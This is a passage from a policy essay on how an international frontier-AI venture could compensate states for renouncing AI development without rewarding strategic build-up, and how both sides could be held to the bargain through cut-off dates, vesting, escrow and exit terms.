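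| Middle | 5,926 | 5,941 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 |

In the middle forecast, 14% of the credits represented no real reduction, but the plants destroyed about the same amount of gas without credit, because their limits stayed fixed while production would have grown. Munnings and colleagues think this is the most likely outcome. It depends on a forecast that nobody can check, and under the same forecast there would have been no undeserved credits if plants had been unable to exploit the rules. In an AI venture, the two errors would not cancel out, because even if the total were right, a state that exaggerated its baseline would hold shares that belonged to a state that received too little credit.

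### What happened in Russia when the safeguards went

Stronger evidence comes from Russia, where the same factories operated before and after a rule change. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) summarises a study by Schneider and Kollmuss of two industrial sites in Joint Implementation, a similar scheme for industrialised countries. Both sites produced HFC-23 and another powerful greenhouse gas, sulphur hexafluoride.

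Two of the three projects at these sites began with safeguards like those in the CDM, but dropped them in June 2011, retroactive to January 2010. Waste gas rose abruptly from the second quarter of 2011, to levels far above anything in the plants' records or forecasts. Most of the increase came from producing more waste per ton of product, and much less from higher output. The third project never had any safeguards, and its waste also rose well above past levels. Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the sites received 28 to 33 million credits too many, or 66–79% of the credits for the periods without safeguards. At the mid-2011 price of over €10 each, the excess credits were worth at least €280 million.

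According to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*, Kollmuss said the researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the timing. The timing is hard to explain otherwise, since both gases increased at both sites just when more waste began to earn more credits.

Independent auditors did not prevent this. The original project documents stated that the sites had already destroyed some of their HFC-23 before the projects began, which should have reduced their claims. The revised documents stated that the sites had destroyed none. A different auditing firm confirmed each version. In some periods the sites reported destroying more gas than they had produced, and the auditor did not object. An AI agreement might have the same problem if it let states correct their own records after learning how shares would be calculated.

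A chemical plant can produce more waste gas at almost no cost, but a state that wants more chips has to buy them, so a build-up of chips would probably be slower and smaller. Research posts are more like the waste gas, because a state can add them by relabelling staff.

### Weapons built to be traded away

Governments have also paid for weapons partly to have something to give up. *The bargaining chip and SALT* (Bresler and Gray, 1977) discusses this practice in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Richard Nixon's administration defended Safeguard, an expensive missile defence system, partly as a bargaining chip, and in 1972 the two countries agreed to limit their missile defences.

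The long-range cruise missile was less successful as a bargaining chip. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, supported it partly as something to trade, but the armed forces came to want it for its own sake, and the United States deployed it in the 1980s. AI programmes could easily follow the same course. If a government built a cluster in order to give it up, engineers, customers and a ministry would soon depend on it, and the government might then ask for much more in return than it had first intended.

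If both sides insist on equal forces, a weapon that one side builds as a bargaining chip also gives the other a reason to build its own. When they trade the two weapons away, both sides have spent money to end up where they started.

In the arms talks, a government at least had to persuade its opponent that a new weapon was worth a concession. Under a renunciation key, it would automatically earn shares for each new unit of AI capability it renounced, even if nobody else cared about it.

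### Leverage without building

A state may be able to win concessions without building anything. William Spaniel's *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019) models this for nuclear weapons. A state that could build weapons threatens to do so, and its rival can offer concessions first. Suppose the weapons would cost the state $30 billion and bring it $50 billion in concessions. It would gain $20 billion by building, so it should accept any offer above that. The rival would rather pay $25 billion now than $50 billion later. Both do better with such a deal because nobody spends $30 billion on weapons. The state keeps receiving concessions because it could still build if they stopped.

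In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, argues that a state gets the most leverage from a moderate amount of nuclear latency, the ability to make nuclear weapons without having made them. A state with too little can't credibly threaten to build weapons, while one with too much can't credibly promise to stop, because it could produce them soon after signing an agreement.

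If these accounts apply to AI, the most capable states need not build more to bargain well. But a key based on working chips rewards only what a state has built. In Spaniel's example the state receives $25 billion for what it could do, but under the key it would have to build first to receive anything. The founders would then encourage wasteful building that a direct bargain avoids.

The venture could instead compensate states for their potential to build frontier AI, but inspectors cannot test a state's claim to have that potential. The ability to enrich uranium, by contrast, leaves physical evidence such as centrifuges. Some states might build a computing cluster just to prove they were serious. A negotiated minimum payment for the two or three most plausible contenders would probably work better than adding potential to the formula for allocating shares.

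MacAskill suggests a more active form of leverage in his Forethought paper. Democratic countries that want the United States to join an international project could buy as many chips as possible and declare that they will use them only in that project. The other threats he lists include starting a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI". He admits many of these threats seem unlikely today but thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close. He also thinks the threats would not need to be very credible, because his plan leaves the United States in control of most decisions.

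Such purchases would be less wasteful than building capability in order to surrender it, because the venture would use the chips. But countries would still be tempted to buy early and claim shares for stopping later. The agreement could prevent this by treating the chips as a contribution and crediting them at their market price when the venture receives them. A country would then get back roughly what its chips were worth and would not profit from having threatened to use them elsewhere.

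Most states build AI clusters for reasons other than compensation. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, and this is happening without any compensation for renouncing it. A state that doubled its holdings in the year before an agreement might have wanted revenue, military strength, a better bargaining position or more shares, and its own officials might disagree about which mattered most. Rules that require inspectors to prove a motive would therefore be nearly useless. It is better to ensure that late building earns no extra shares, whatever the reason for it.

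### How well the remedies work

In the four-state example, suppose one of the states with 5 units spends $44 billion to build 10 more shortly before the agreement, while the others build nothing. The table shows how this changes the value of its shares, assuming it surrenders the new chips before they earn anything.

| Rule | Shares without the new chips | Shares with them | Profit from building |
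| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No remedy | $50 billion | $136 billion | $42 billion |
| All units count half | $50 billion | $136 billion | $42 billion |
| New units count half | $50 billion | $95 billion | $1 billion |
| New units count a quarter | $50 billion | $73 billion | −$21 billion |
| Growth counts only up to 20% | $50 billion | $59 billion | −$35 billion |
| Cut-off date before the building | $50 billion | $50 billion | −$44 billion |
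| Equal payment to the four states | $250 billion | $250 billion | −$44 billion |

Munnings and colleagues discuss discounts as one of the remedies for future projects like those that destroyed HFC-23. In a carbon scheme, regulators can halve the reward for cheating by halving every project's credits. But a uniform discount changes nothing in a fixed pool, because each state's share stays the same, so the discount has to apply only to recent growth. Averaging chip counts over two years has a similar effect, since chips that appear only in the second count earn half credit.

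In the example, half credit still leaves the state a small profit on its first new unit. The profit disappears only if new units count for less than 46% as much as old ones, which is the $4.4 billion cost divided by the $9.5 billion reward. If the state can earn $2 billion from each unit before surrendering it, the threshold falls to 25%. The founders would have to guess these numbers, and their discount would be too small if the pool turned out to be worth more than they expected.

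A cap on growth limits the damage but does not remove the incentive to build. With a 20% cap, the state would build one unit instead of 10, gain $9.4 billion in extra shares and keep $5 billion after costs. Every state would presumably grow to its limit, as the 12 chemical plants produced up to theirs.

Equal payments remove the reward for building each extra unit, but they create a large reward for having a programme at all. If a fifth state could qualify by building a single unit, it would spend $4.4 billion and receive $200 billion. Equal payments avoid encouraging build-up only if a state can qualify without building anything, as it could under MacAskill's plan.

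Schneider proposed using an ambitious benchmark in place of the HFC-23 levels that plants reported. This made sense for chemical plants, because engineers know roughly how much waste a well-run plant produces, but there is no similar standard for how many chips a country should have. A benchmark could still help with research posts. If frontier developers typically employ a certain number of researchers for every 10,000 H100-equivalents, the members could ignore any posts above that ratio, so that a state could not earn shares by reclassifying its lecturers as researchers.

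A retroactive cut-off date, one that has already passed when the founders announce it, is the most effective of these remedies. Munnings and colleagues recommend that regulators avoid announcing a scheme while companies can still influence their baselines. Governments cannot keep negotiations over frontier AI secret for long, but a past date serves the same purpose because no state can go back and build more. It also requires relatively few old records. Inspectors could count the chips a state has now and use serial numbers and delivery records to exclude those that arrived later.

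However, the cut-off date cannot be long before the agreement takes effect. If every state's computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, a cut-off one year before covers only 30% of the computing power they will surrender, and a cut-off two years before covers 9%. A state that had kept building after the cut-off, with no aim of gaining compensation, would have to give up most of its chips without receiving shares for them, and might refuse to sign. Fast-growing states would object most, for the same reasons they prefer a late baseline.

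The founders could avoid this by buying the later chips for cash, at the lower of their cost and resale value. The state would lose less by joining, but it could not profit from building. If it had spent $44 billion on new clusters that would now resell for $35 billion, it would receive $35 billion in cash and no additional shares. This would be expensive for the founders, though they could resell the chips for permitted work or use them in the venture.

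The opening day of formal talks is probably the latest safe cut-off date. Governments would know of the talks a few weeks earlier, but large clusters take too long to build for that to change their holdings much. States with cash could still buy chips from existing owners, so the agreement could credit the earlier owner for chips transferred shortly before the cut-off.

### When states expect another round

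A cut-off works only if states believe that the founders will not pay again. Suppose the first agreement credits only chips from before 2027, and a small state considers building a new unit in 2028 for $4.4 billion. If the state thinks a second agreement would pay $9.5 billion for the unit, a 46% chance of that agreement is enough to justify the cost. If the unit also earns $2 billion in the meantime, a 25% chance is enough.

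Fishing fleets show how such expectations arise. When there are too many boats for the available fish, governments sometimes pay owners to give up their vessels or licences. Many critics had already objected that new boats tend to replace those the government buys. *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries* (Clark, Munro and Sumaila, 2005) goes further and shows that if fishermen anticipate buybacks, the buybacks generally harm both the economics of the fishery and the fish. A boat is a safer investment if the government may later buy it, so owners invest more than they otherwise would, which helps to enlarge the fleet, or hold on to licences they are not using.

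Economists call this a time consistency problem. The government does best by promising, before anyone builds, never to pay again, but once there are too many boats, it does best by breaking that promise. *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative*, a follow-up article by Clark, Munro and colleagues, examines whether individual catch quotas would solve the problem. It concludes that quotas cannot be relied on to remove it completely and that governments may need to combine them with taxes.

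Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, made a similar point in a comment on Schneider's article. He argued that a better baseline would not have been enough, because the board in charge of the credits could not credibly refuse to grant them. In his model, a developer decides whether to build a plant that is worthwhile only with credits, and the board then decides whether to grant them.

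Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plant would emit 100 tons, or 10 tons with equipment to destroy the gas, and that the developer's next best project would emit 5. The board would prefer that nobody built the plant. But once the plant exists, the board grants credits, because emissions would be 10 tons with them and 100 without. The developer foresees this and builds the plant. Emissions are then 10 tons instead of 5, even though the board understood all of this from the start.

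The founders would face the same choice if a state built a new cluster after the cut-off. They could refuse to pay and leave a rival programme running, or pay and encourage the next one. Calel argues that repeating the game would not help, since a developer does best by always building as long as the board always pays. This seems too pessimistic. The argument shows that the bad outcome can last, but a board that refused to pay a few times might still deter developers who would lose money without the credits.

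The later history of HFC-23 supports both views. The European Union stopped accepting credits from these projects after April 2013, so a buyer can refuse to pay. But HFC-23 emissions reached a record 17,300 tons in 2019, according to EIA. Other plants were also producing the gas, so this does not prove that the projects stopped destroying it when the payments ended, but it illustrates the risk that emissions will rise if a buyer refuses to pay. Since 2020, an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has required its members to capture and destroy HFC-23. A state that joins an AI agreement should likewise accept that it must shut down, without payment, anything it builds above its limit after the cut-off.

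The founders will want states outside the agreement to join later, and refusing latecomers any shares would keep them out. The founders could instead estimate what every state, signatory or not, held on the original cut-off date. A latecomer would earn shares for what it had on that date and nothing for what it built afterwards. The estimates would be rough for countries that refused inspections, though sales records would give some idea of their holdings.

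Existing shareholders would help to defend this rule, because any extra credit for a newcomer would dilute their own shares.

The founders would have less reason to break their promise if new programmes were hard to start. *Buybacks in Fisheries*, from the commission that manages tuna fishing in the eastern Pacific (IATTC), finds that the long-run gains from a buyback depend on limiting new investment in boats. Many shipyards can build a fishing boat, whereas the leading AI chips depend on TSMC and ASML. If Taiwan and the Netherlands agreed to stop large deliveries of chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement, a state hoping to be compensated a second time would struggle to build anything worth buying out. Huawei's chips would not be covered unless China joined.

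## Paying out the shares and holding both sides to the bargain

Either side can break the agreement once it takes effect. A state can collect its shares and quietly rebuild its programme, or the venture's leading members can wait until the state has dismantled everything, then issue themselves cheap new shares or stop paying dividends. Paying out the shares later protects the leading members but leaves the state more exposed.

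### How quickly a state can rebuild

The timing of payment should depend on how easily the state could undo its renunciation.

| What the state gives up | Time to restore it | When to pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of its training methods | None, because researchers remember them | Over time, if at all |
| Chips in storage | Weeks, if a data centre is standing ready | Over time |
| Research teams | Months, if the people are still in the country | Over time |
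| Dismantled data centres | About 4 to 12 months | Unrecoverable costs at once, the rest over time |
| Chip factories | Years | Mostly at once |

The times for data centres come from *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which reports that the fastest build of a frontier data centre took about four months and that the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale should take 12 months. The other times are rough estimates. The time needed to replace scrapped chips is harder to estimate, because a state can replace them only if someone will sell it new ones.

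Suppose a state is to receive 2% of a venture worth $1,000 billion, or $20 billion. It has scrapped equipment worth $6 billion, which it could not get back by leaving, and it would gain $12 billion by resuming development. The founders want to hold back at least $12 billion, so that the state would lose as much as it gained. The state wants at least $6 billion at once, so that it is not out of pocket if the founders default. Any immediate payment between $6 billion and $8 billion satisfies both:

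irrecoverable loss ≤ immediate payment ≤ stake − gain from resuming

This assumes that inspectors always catch a violation. If they caught only 80% of violations, and the state kept its gain even when caught, the founders would have to hold back 12 ÷ 0.8 = $15 billion. That would leave at most $5 billion to pay up front, which is too little for the state, so the founders would have to offer a larger stake or improve the inspections.

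### A 2% stake over eight years

Under vesting, the venture releases shares in stages as long as the state keeps its commitments. The next table compares four ways of releasing the 2% over eight years. In each case, the state resumes development during the third year and forfeits the shares the venture has not yet released. The figures are percentage points of the venture, each worth $10 billion.

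| Schedule | Kept | Forfeited in year three | Left to lose in year eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal yearly instalments | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 at once, then equal instalments | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.18 |
| Instalments that grow each year | 0.17 | 1.83 | 0.44 |
| Everything at the end of year eight | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With equal instalments, the state keeps $5 billion and forfeits $15 billion, so it would lose money by resuming for a gain of $12 billion. But by the fourth anniversary it has only $10 billion left to lose, and resuming becomes profitable. If it received 0.6 points at once, resuming would become profitable by the second anniversary. After eight years, no schedule gives it a financial reason not to resume.

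Companies use vesting to keep employees for a few years, whereas the founders presumably want a renunciation to last longer. The founders could pay dividends every year but leave the shares open to forfeiture for as long as the limits on development apply. A state that resumed development in year three would then keep two years of dividends and lose the whole 2%. But the state would never own its shares outright, so it would need stronger protection against false accusations. The other members should not receive the forfeited shares, or they would profit from accusing it.

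The state may also find it easier to break out as time passes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind. Both stop improving their AI, but their stocks of chips keep growing. If the follower secretly resumed on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumed after two years, it would need only 5.7 months. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond, so it would need more intensive monitoring. With Gan's figures, after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to nearly 32 months.

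These dates are only illustrative, since Gan concedes that there is no evidence for some of the values behind them. The dates would also be later if states had surrendered their chips. The model is mainly a warning about agreements that let states keep adding chips under a cap or for permitted uses.

It also suggests that inspectors don't need to catch every violation. On Gan's scale, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a breakout that the rival fails to answer is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. A country has no reason to cheat if its chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or 32%.

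The necessary chance of being caught falls further if the country would also lose shares. If the shares were worth 0.5 on the same scale, that chance would be 0.7 ÷ 2.7, or 26%. The most intensive monitoring the two countries could manage would then be enough for a little over two years instead of 19 months, leaving aside what the shares cost the leader. This works only if the country can still forfeit the shares in the second year and beyond.

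*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is more pessimistic. It describes promises of AI restraint as not credible, because developers can train models covertly and have an overwhelming incentive to do so once others stop. That claim seems too strong for large training runs, since inspectors can count the chips those runs require. It is more convincing for improving existing models, which takes far less equipment.

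### How new shares shrink an old stake

The state also has to worry about the venture's conduct. Suppose the venture has 1 billion shares worth $1,000 each, and the state owns 20 million of them, or 2%. If the venture issues another 1 billion shares, the state's fraction falls to 1%. What happens to its wealth depends on the price of the new shares:

value of stake = state's shares × (old value of venture + money raised) ÷ (old shares + new shares)

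If the buyers pay the full $1,000 a share, the venture is worth $2,000 billion and the state's 1% is still worth $20 billion. If the founders sell the shares to themselves for $100 each, the venture is worth $1,100 billion and the state's 1% is worth $11 billion, so the founders gain the $9 billion the state loses. In both cases, the state's votes count for half as much as before.

One remedy is a right to buy new shares in proportion to existing holdings. The state could spend $2 billion on 20 million of the cheap shares. It would then own 2% of $1,100 billion, or $22 billion, which leaves it no worse off after subtracting the $2 billion it spent. If it lacked the cash, the venture could instead give it about 16.7 million free shares, which would restore the value of its stake to $20 billion.

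Guaranteeing the state a permanent 2% stake would be too generous. After a sale of new shares at full price, its stake would be worth $40 billion, including part of the money other investors had paid in. An anti-dilution clause should therefore cover only sales below fair value, as judged by an independent valuer.

The founders could also keep the number of shares the same but leave no profits to distribute, for instance by having the venture sell its services cheaply to their own companies. Anti-dilution terms would not prevent this. A minimum yearly payment or one based on revenue would be harder to avoid.

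### Fearon on concessions that weaken the giver

A state can negotiate all these terms while it still has a programme to give up. It is harder to explain why the founders would honour them once it has given the programme up. The political scientist James Fearon studied a similar problem in disputes over territory, where a state that gives up land also becomes easier to defeat.

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that divide territory in successive rounds. State 1 proposes a division, and State 2 accepts it or goes to war. Each state's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it held in the previous round. If State 2 accepts, it gets a round of peace but enters the next round weaker.

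In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its fraction of the territory. State 1 can then take an extra slice in every round:

slice = c × (1 − δ)²

Here c is State 2's loss from fighting a war, on a scale where holding all the territory for one round is worth 1. δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a state values the next round compared with this one. If c is 1 and δ is 0.9, each slice is 1% of the territory. State 2 never finds 1% worth a war, so it eventually loses everything. If land had no effect on strength, State 1 could take 10% more than its military odds alone would justify, but only once.

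The concessions stop at a rough balance if extra territory adds little to a state's strength, but if it adds a lot, the side that starts out weaker is nearly or completely eliminated.

Peace can break down when a small concession by State 2, such as surrendering the near bank of a river, would cause a sudden jump in State 1's power. Both states would be better off if State 1 could commit to not exploiting its new position, but nothing binds it to that promise. State 2 may therefore fight at once, though in Fearon's model this happens only if power is already somewhat unbalanced.

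In an AI agreement, capability takes the place of territory, and the alternative to a deal is usually a continued race rather than a war. When a state signs, its share reflects the trouble it could cause by staying in the race. Once it has dismantled its programme, the founders can reopen the terms, and the state has little left to threaten them with.

Dismantling in small steps, with a payment for each, reduces the risk of any one step. However, the state may refuse to part with its last cluster able to train a frontier model. Even if it gave up that cluster, the founders could cut the state's income a little each year, never by enough to make rebuilding worthwhile.

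In *Part III* of a series on controlling AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) estimate when two rival powers would keep an agreement. Suppose each values winning the race 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and the first to defect has a 75% chance of winning. A 10% risk of catastrophe from racing could then be enough to keep both in the agreement. This is encouraging for two states that could each resume racing. But founders who stop paying a state that has dismantled its AI capability do not restart a race, so the risk of catastrophe deters them much less. Aarne and Petrie also think states that are falling behind may prefer to use their leverage while they still have it. For a renouncing state, this means securing its protections before it scraps anything.

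### Ukraine's assurances after 1994

Ukraine's security assurances show how a promise can fail after a state has disarmed. In the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994), signed in Budapest, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, not to use force or economic coercion against it, and to seek UN Security Council action in certain cases of aggression. The last train of warheads reached Russia on 1 June 1996, according to Brookings (2014). Russia then had the warheads and could still veto Security Council action.

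The early disputes were small. A Brookings piece published two months before Russia annexed Crimea mentions a quarrel over Tuzla Island in 2003 and Russian trade sanctions in 2013, and notes that Ukraine had never invoked the memorandum. These disputes look a little like Fearon's slices, although the annexation and the 2022 invasion were large. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations only in October 2014, after losing Crimea.

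The signatories also left the strength of the promise unclear. The English text uses the word "assurances", while the Ukrainian and Russian texts use "guarantees", according to 24 Канал's *Гарантії чи запевнення* (2026). Washington avoided the stronger word because it would have implied a duty to defend Ukraine by force and required Senate approval. Ukraine's president now wants the US Congress and European parliaments to ratify any new guarantees, according to UNN's *My signature will be under a strong agreement*. But Khaleej Times' *Ukraine cannot risk another Budapest Memorandum as Trump delays guarantees* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Donald Trump said a peace deal had to come first. Ukraine would then again have to make concessions before knowing what protection it would get.

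The exchange of warheads for reactor fuel and help with dismantling went much better, and Brookings describes it as fairly smooth. One likely reason is that each side could watch the other's deliveries and stop its own if they fell short. The security promise had to last long after the final delivery, when Ukraine had nothing left to withhold.

The comparison with AI fails in two respects. Ukraine could not have used its weapons because Russia held the launch codes, according to the Kyiv Independent's *30 years ago today, Ukraine traded nuclear arms for security assurances* (2024). The warheads also had short shelf lives, and Ukraine could not refurbish them. Experts disagree about whether keeping them would have been wise, so nobody can say with confidence that disarmament caused the invasion. A state that closes a working AI programme gives up something it can use, so its bargaining power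 may fall further than Ukraine's did.

The second difference favours the AI state. A venture can deposit money with a neutral party in advance, which no one could do with the military protection Ukraine needed.

### Escrow, arbitration and keys

In escrow, a neutral institution holds the shares and releases them when the state or the venture meets agreed conditions. This stops the founders from cancelling the shares and the state from selling them before it has done what it agreed to. But the founders could move the staff and models to a new company, leaving the institution with shares in a company that has neither. The institution should therefore hold cash as well. In the example of the 2% stake, $6 billion would cover what the state could not recover. This cash would replace the immediate payment if the state could claim it without the founders' consent.

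An arbitration tribunal would decide when to release the cash or declare the shares forfeit. It would have to work quickly, because a state can build a data centre in four months and a legal dispute can take years. While a case is pending, the escrow holder could keep the disputed dividends so that neither side gained from delay. The tribunal would have little power over a government that ignored it, but it could decide what happened to whatever was in escrow.

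Blocking votes on dilution or access have a similar weakness, because they work only while the founders obey the venture's charter. Aarne and Petrie propose a technical version of these votes, in which a tamper-resistant processor added to AI chips would check what the chips do and could enforce agreed rules. In one design, each major participant would have to cryptographically sign every rule change, and each update would expire after perhaps three months. In another, each bloc of states could disable much of the others' computing power.

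A renouncing state that held one of these keys would keep some bargaining power after its own chips were gone, which addresses Fearon's problem more directly than any contract clause. But the state could also block the venture's work to demand more money. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could secretly break the protections on its own chips and then refuse to sign the update that repaired them. They consider such rulesets technically difficult, so a venture founded soon could not rely on them.

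The same hardware might secure access to the venture's models. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a developer could place a model on another state's protected chips so that the developer could not later withdraw it and the state could not copy it. Even if the venture defaulted, the state's hospitals and companies could keep using the last version they had received.

### Leaving the agreement

Finke reviewed the exit terms of earlier treaties on arms and the environment and found that none specified when the treaty's purpose had been achieved. The terms mostly deal with states that want to leave early. For an agreement limiting AI, Finke recommends a term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary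 circumstances, with four months' notice.

If the agreement lasted five years but the shares vested in equal instalments over eight, the state would have received 1.25 of its 2 points when the term ended. If the members ended the agreement together, the state could reasonably keep those points and lose its claim to the rest, because it would be free to rebuild the capability it renounced. If the founders withdrew or defaulted, the remaining 0.75 points should vest at once. If the state withdrew, it should forfeit at least that much.

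Finke chose a notice period of four months because that is the least time in which a state outside the agreement might build a competing data centre. This suits members whose own data centres are still running. A state that has dismantled its data centres may need a year to rebuild, so if the founders left on four months' notice, it could be without a programme for eight months while theirs advanced. The founders should therefore have to give at least 12 months' notice. The Washington Naval Treaty, which required two years' notice, offers some precedent for a long period where rebuilding is slow.

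The members also need to decide who judges whether a withdrawal is lawful. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed the decision, and withdrew again in 2003, citing hostile American policy. According to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal. In an AI venture, a similar dispute would leave the escrow holder unsure whether to release or cancel the state's shares, unless the treaty let the tribunal decide.

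If the venture stops paying a state, that state should at least be free to develop AI again. But this right is of little use if the founders control the supply of chips. The state could keep its old chips under seal in a third country and reclaim them after a default, but with the world's computing power growing 3.3-fold a year, they would soon be a small share of the total. A contract to buy a set amount of current computing power would hold its value better, provided the founders didn't control the supplier.

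Rebuilding can also be dangerous. A defence expert told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine would need "months, if not years" to build the facilities for making nuclear weapons, could not do so secretly, and would give Russia every incentive to strike first. A large data centre is also hard to hide. A great power such as China might deter interference for long enough to rebuild, and the founders know this, so its right to recover capability would be a somewhat credible threat. A smaller state would probably do better to insist on more cash in escrow.
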